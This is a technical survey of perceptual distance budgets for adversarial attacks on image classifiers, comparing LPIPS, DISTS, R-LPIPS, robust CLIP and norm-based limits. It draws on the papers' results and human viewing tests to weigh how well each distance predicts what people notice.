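Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After rescaling, they change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a difference of length 0.28. If nothing else changes, the root-mean-square difference over the four positions gives a distance of 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because both rescale to (0.6, 0.8). Two different images can therefore have an LPIPS distance of zero, which can't happen with a norm.

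### Attacks within an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced ‖δ‖p ≤ ε with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and adapted PGD to the new constraint. To first order, a small perturbation δ changes the activations by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ. The best step of size η is then proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss. If J were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary ℓ2 step along g. Suppose instead that LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to one direction as to another, and the loss is equally sensitive to both. The best step moves 100 times as far in the direction to which LPIPS is less sensitive. That is desirable if people also overlook changes in that direction, but the attack works the same way if they don't.

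For a photograph, JᵀJ has about 150,000 rows, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of a standard iterative method. It also has to approximate the projection. Laidlaw and colleagues call this attack PPGD. A second attack, LPA, adds a penalty for exceeding the budget, raises the penalty if the result is still outside the budget, and projects at the end.

LPIPS distance can be measured with the network under attack or with a separate one. Using the network under attack makes the budget circular, because an invisible change that fools the network by moving its activations a long way also has a large LPIPS distance and may fall outside the budget. In one comparison on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a defended network kept 40% to 54% accuracy under LPA when its own activations set the budget, but only 2% to 4% when AlexNet's did. Laidlaw and colleagues had doubled the AlexNet budget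 because AlexNet's distances are about twice as high, so the budgets were only roughly matched.

### How visible were the attacks?

They then tested how visible seven attacks were, each at three strengths. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. Each strength received about 1,000 answers. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table gives the percentage of altered pairs they called different.

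| Attack | Bounds | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| ℓ2 | 600, 1,200 and 2,400 levels | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG frequencies | 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25 | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| Moving pixels (StAdv) | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| PPGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14 | 27 | 45 |

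Average LPIPS distances from AlexNet correlated with these percentages at 0.94. Distances from even an untrained network predicted the percentages better than the ℓ2 norm did. This test is harder than ranking stronger and weaker versions of similar noise, because the attacks move pixels and change colours as well as adding noise. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it provides little evidence about individual photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose AlexNet because it did best of several networks on the same data.

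The last two rows show a problem with treating LPIPS as a visibility budget. At the same bound of 0.5, people called 27% of the LPA pairs different but only 9% of the PPGD pairs, though some of the gap may come from PPGD not using its whole budget. People called LPA pairs different more than six times as often as identical pairs, which is hard to reconcile with Laidlaw and colleagues' description of LPA as imperceptible.

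The budget worked better in training. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images from a fast version of LPA. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 under attacks at the medium bounds. "All five" is the share of images the classifier labels correctly under all of the first five attacks in the table above.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
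| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT with AlexNet matched the accuracy of ℓ2 training on unaltered images and on ℓ2 attacks. It also doubled accuracy against all five attacks, although it had trained on none of them. This is an advantage for anyone who can't predict the kind of attack. But the near-zero accuracy against LPA means that PAT did not make the classifier robust within an LPIPS budget of 0.5.

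### Colour and frequency budgets

Simpler perceptual budgets each use one fact about vision. Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large, so colour-difference formulas convert pixels to scales closer to perceived lightness, colourfulness and hue. CIEDE2000, the current standard formula, also corrects for parts of colour space where people are more or less sensitive to differences. But it compares colours pixel by pixel, so it doesn't distinguish a smooth change from speckle.

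Frequency budgets rely on the fact that people see very fine patterns poorly. The JPEG attack in the viewing test changes the wave coefficients that JPEG compression stores. JPEG records fine waves more coarsely than broad ones, so the same bound allows larger changes to fine detail. Watson's model also accounts for masking by texture. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) includes a modified form of this model in its tests.

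DISTS, another learned distance, is less sensitive to changes in texture. It applies formulas like those of structural similarity to a network's activations, comparing the two images' average activations over the whole image and measuring how their activations vary together. Replacing one patch of grass with another can therefore give a small distance even if no blade is in the same place. This is sensible for judging image quality, but someone comparing the two pictures could spot the replacement.

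### Attacking the distance itself

A learned distance is computed by a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples too. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on triplets of images, each a reference and two distorted copies. They kept the 12,227 triplets for which all the human judges agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. For each distance, they took the copy that was closer to the reference by that measure and perturbed it until the other copy was closer.

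The paper's PGD attack could change each value by at most about 4 levels, and a second attack changed a single pixel. The table gives the percentage of all triplets on which each distance matched people's judgments, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Distance | Before attack | After PGD | After one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 37.5 | 66.2 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 20.4 | 16.7 |
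| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 10.5 | 30.8 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 72.4 | 30.6 |

Of the metrics tested, LPIPS matched human judgments best before the attack and worst after PGD. Plain ℓ2 matched them better than both versions of LPIPS under both attacks. Ghildyal and Liu judged the perturbations invisible from their average size and their own inspection, and didn't ask the human judges to assess the attacked images. Assuming invisibility is reasonable for PGD, which changed the LPIPS triplets by an average of only 1.0 to 1.3 levels (root mean square), but less safe for a conspicuous pixel in a 64 × 64 image.

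These attacks increase the distance the formula gives for a similar image. A budget based on that distance would rule out changes people wouldn't notice, making an attack look weaker than it is. Underestimating the distance is worse for a claim of invisibility, because the budget then allows visible changes. The LPA results are better evidence of this second error, since the attacker in LPA searches for damaging changes that have a small distance under the formula.

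In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) raised LPIPS as high as they could with changes of at most 0.05, about 13 levels. Nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image exceeded 0.5, the threshold for a visible difference that they took from Laidlaw and colleagues. But the viewing test doesn't support that threshold, because people called fewer than half of the pairs different even at a bound of 1. Some of the high LPIPS values may still be correct, since people noticed 39% of the ℓ∞ attacks at 8 levels and a change of 13 levels may therefore be visible.

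The two teams' numbers may not be on the same scale. The formula in *R-LPIPS* adds up squared differences without taking the square root. Ignoring the weights, 0.5 on that scale is about 0.71 on the other.

### Distances trained to resist attack

Ghazanfari and colleagues then refitted the weights of LPIPS with adversarial training to produce a new distance, R-LPIPS. On one group of distortions, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on one of the two distorted images lowered agreement with human judgments from 83.5% to 68.4% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS.

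Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS as a budget to attack the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with PAT. With a bound of 0.5, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.3%, compared with 2.1% to 26.6% under the LPIPS attacks. They concluded that stronger attacks break the defence. But R-LPIPS assigns much smaller values than LPIPS to the same pixel changes, so, as with nuclear-norm budgets, the R-LPIPS budget probably allows larger perturbations. They say the perturbations are invisible but report no test with viewers.

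More recent distances resist attacks much better. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) further trained the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. They measured similarity by the angle between two images' encodings. The table gives the percentage of triplets for which the results matched human judgments on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, shape and number of objects.

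| Distance | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, three networks tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP, not tuned on NIGHTS | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training here improved agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3% before any tuning, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On the smaller image patches used to develop LPIPS, where the distortions are closer to noise and blur, the robust distances did much worse. The best result under the ℓ∞ attack was 30.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

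Despite its success on NIGHTS, robust CLIP can't be expected to measure when a change of up to 4 levels becomes visible, because it is trained to give an image nearly the same encoding before and after such a change. It is better suited to recognizing that two images have the same content. In a test of filters for pornographic images, attacks of 8/255 were designed to make unsafe pictures resemble safe ones. A filter based on robust CLIP caught 75% of the unsafe pictures, compared with about 4% for ordinary CLIP and 5% for DreamSim.

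*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) targets visible quality more directly. Its network combines maps of structural similarity, local detail, colour difference and texture. Under attacks not used in training, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84.

They also prove a bound on the network's error. During training, some images in each batch stay unattacked and serve as anchors. The theorem assumes three things:

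- The predicted score of every anchor is within ε of its human rating.
- Every attacked image has a human rating within η of an anchor above it and an anchor below it.
- No attacked image's predicted score passes the wrong side of its neighbouring anchors by more than Rδ, where R is the range of ratings in the batch.

Every prediction in the batch is then within ε + η + Rδ of the human rating. On a ten-point scale with ε = 0.1, η = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.45 points. The proof is simple and correct, but its third assumption concerns attacks that the trainer has already run, so the bound doesn't guarantee the score of a new image under a new attack.

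The perceptual distances meant to replace norms still depend on norms for their own robustness. The attacks in *BiRQA*, like those used to train R-LPIPS and robust CLIP, stay within ℓp budgets, and LipSim's certificate covers perturbations within an ℓ2 ball.

### Capping the largest change in an ℓ1 attack

A norm budget can also be improved by adding a second norm. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget B but ruled out very large isolated changes with a cap c on each value:

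‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c.

After every step, the attack replaces the perturbation with the nearest one that satisfies both limits and the valid pixel range. It shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and clips any entry whose absolute value is still above the cap. Suppose a step produces (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), the absolute values may add up to at most B = 0.6, the cap on each entry is c = 0.4, and the pixel range adds no further restriction. Then λ = 0.15 gives (0.4, 0.15, −0.05), whose absolute values add up to 0.6. A program can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, without running a neural network.

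They tested three attacks on six ordinary classifiers, with B = 4 on the CIFAR sets and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. At the tightest such cap for each combination, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. Large isolated changes were therefore mostly unnecessary to fool these networks.

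The cap has to apply during the attack's search. On CIFAR-10, clipping finished perturbations at 16/255 left one attack with 47% success and another with 4%, whereas both reached about 92% when they searched within the cap. Results were less uniform on adversarially trained classifiers. Against two networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks, one of the attacks needed the full uncapped range to keep 95% of its success.

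The next table gives median distances for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Cap | Success, uncapped → capped (%) | LPIPS, uncapped → capped | DISTS, uncapped → capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1 | 4/255 | 89.4 → 85.5 | 0.0155 → 0.0049 | 0.0194 → 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6 → 83.7 | 0.0098 → 0.0073 | 0.0126 → 0.0104 |
| FMN-ℓ1 | 8/255 | 90.1 → 88.6 | 0.0041 → 0.0025 | 0.0065 → 0.0044 |

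Both distances also fell when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which the capped and uncapped versions both succeeded. So the drop wasn't just a result of the cap leaving easier images in the sample.

In this experiment, LPIPS, a learned distance, added little information beyond the ℓ2 norm. Spreading a fixed ℓ1 total over more values lowers the ℓ2 norm. If the ℓ1 totals stayed the same, the paper's figures for how widely the changes spread imply that the ℓ2 norm fell by about 66%, 29% and 46% for the three attacks. LPIPS fell by 68%, 26% and 38%.

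Shirian and colleagues say that the lower values support a claim of lower measured distortion, but not a claim that the changes are imperceptible to people or below a visibility threshold. They tested no viewers, and a percentage reduction doesn't show whether a change is below that threshold. The changes might have been invisible even without the cap, or might still be visible with it.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) are equally careful in *RAID*, a set of adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They made the images with PGD and two other attacks. The table gives averages ± standard deviations.

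| ℓ∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. Because the standard deviations are large, images attacked under the same ℓ∞ budget can have very different LPIPS values. An image one standard deviation above the 8/255 average scores 0.16, while one a standard deviation below the 16/255 average scores only 0.11. The ℓ1 attacks, which also capped the change to each value at 8/255, scored less than a tenth of *RAID*'s average at that limit, largely because their ℓ1 budget lets them change only a small share of the values by that much.

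Other papers do infer invisibility from the scores. *T-MLA* (2025), which attacks image compression software, reports an average DISTS of 0.0008, compared with 0.161 for a PGD baseline, and concludes that its perturbations are invisible. They may well be, but the signal-to-noise ratio in the same experiment is more direct evidence than the DISTS score. It was 33.3 decibels higher than the baseline's, which corresponds to perturbations about 46 times smaller in ℓ2 norm.

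*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because individual measures can disagree on adversarial images and can be attacked. Nine measures are better than one, but their agreement isn't nine independent pieces of evidence, because an attack on one measure can also fool others. Ghildyal and Liu built perturbations against the AlexNet version of LPIPS, and their strongest combined attack also reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct judgements and 33% of those by DISTS, but only 12% of those by ℓ2.

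### The case for norm budgets

Norm budgets are easy to enforce exactly. An ℓ∞ projection, for example, only clips numbers. PPGD's projection onto a perceptual budget is approximate and takes more computation. By Laidlaw and colleagues' operation counts, one PPGD step with a separate distance network and ten rounds of projection takes about 20 forward and 20 backward passes through a network, while a PGD step takes one of each. The choice of approximation also affects the result. Against one PAT classifier with an AlexNet budget, PPGD left 45.2% accuracy with one projection method and 28.7% with another, so the first figure alone would make the classifier seem much more robust than it is.

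Norm distances can also be compared across papers that state the pixel scale and image size. An LPIPS distance depends on the network, its layers and weights, and whether the implementation takes a square root. For the same CIFAR-10 attacks, the average distance was 1.13 with AlexNet and 0.88 with a PAT-trained ResNet-50. If the classifier being trained is also used to compute the distance, the perturbations that a given budget allows change during training.

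The third advantage of norm budgets is that robustness within them can be proved. Existing certificates use the geometry of norm balls, and they hold whatever search method the attacker uses. A certificate for an LPIPS ball would be possible in principle, but it would only guarantee robustness to changes that are small when measured with the features of a network such as AlexNet.

### Few attackers need a small change

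Gilmer and colleagues made the main argument against norm budgets in 2018, and it also applies to LPIPS budgets. They classified attackers by what their input has to preserve. Some attackers must keep the content of a particular image but can change it visibly, such as someone streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter. Others don't start from a particular input. A spammer can write any message that still sells the product, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over instead of calculating a subtle pattern.

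A perceptual distance draws a better boundary around the original image than a norm does, but these attackers have no reason to stay within either a norm budget of 8/255 or an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

A proponent of norm budgets can answer that failing a narrow test is still informative. A classifier that fails against an attacker who may change each value by only 8 levels also fails against one who may do that and more. Eddoubi and colleagues use *RAID* in this way, as a screen where failure is informative but passing is not conclusive. Failure is therefore a reason to criticize a defence, but success within a norm ball is not enough to recommend one, because it doesn't show how the defence would handle a cropped or new picture.

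### What if nobody knows the right distance?

It is possible to guarantee robustness to invisible changes without knowing the formula for human perception. Let d be any known distance, and make two assumptions:

- Every change that people would miss keeps the image within a distance R of the original.
- The classifier gives the right label to every image within that distance.

The classifier then gives the correct answer after every invisible change, whatever the type of network or attack. The difficulty is how large R has to be.

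Suppose different kinds of change become visible at different values of the distance d, from t for the most noticeable kind to T for the least. The budget R must be at least T to include all the invisible changes. If d is a norm, it grows in proportion to the strength of a change, so the ball of radius R also contains changes of the most noticeable kind at T/t times the strength at which they become visible. Sen and colleagues used this ratio to compare distances, and even their best results were above ten.

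With a ratio that large, the second assumption may be impossible to satisfy. An ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of about 35 levels to include the barely visible rectangle on their cat photograph, yet in the study by Sharif and colleagues, changes of 25.5 levels already led people to give mostly wrong labels. The images differ in size, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they illustrate the conflict. A better distance helps by lowering T/t. Ghildyal and Liu cite a 2020 argument by Mahloujifar and colleagues that better models of perception can lead to stronger robustness guarantees.

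A defender could instead list several distances and train against all of them. This works if at least one of the budgets contains every invisible change, even if the defender doesn't know which one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10 by training on the worst of several attacks. The classifier kept 21.4% accuracy against all the training attacks together, but only 1.1% against LPA, which wasn't used in training.

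### Choosing a distance for each job

A norm is the best choice for comparing attacks and defences because everyone can apply it exactly. Adding a cap on the largest change, as in the ℓ1 study, makes the test more specific and still allows exact projection.

LPIPS is a better first check for invisibility than ℓ∞ when the candidates include recolouring or moved pixels, as long as the attack didn't use LPIPS as its budget or in its loss. When an attack optimizes against a distance, a low value is partly a result of that optimization, so it is weaker evidence that the change is invisible. No value of any distance in these studies predicts what people notice reliably enough to replace a test with viewers.

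A distance based on robust CLIP is the most promising way to screen for perturbations that change an image's true label, because it responds to content and is hard to fool with small changes. It could flag adversarial images whose content seems to have changed, and people could then label those. It can't certify that the other images kept their labels. The result of Tramèr and colleagues implies that doing so would be as hard as classification itself.
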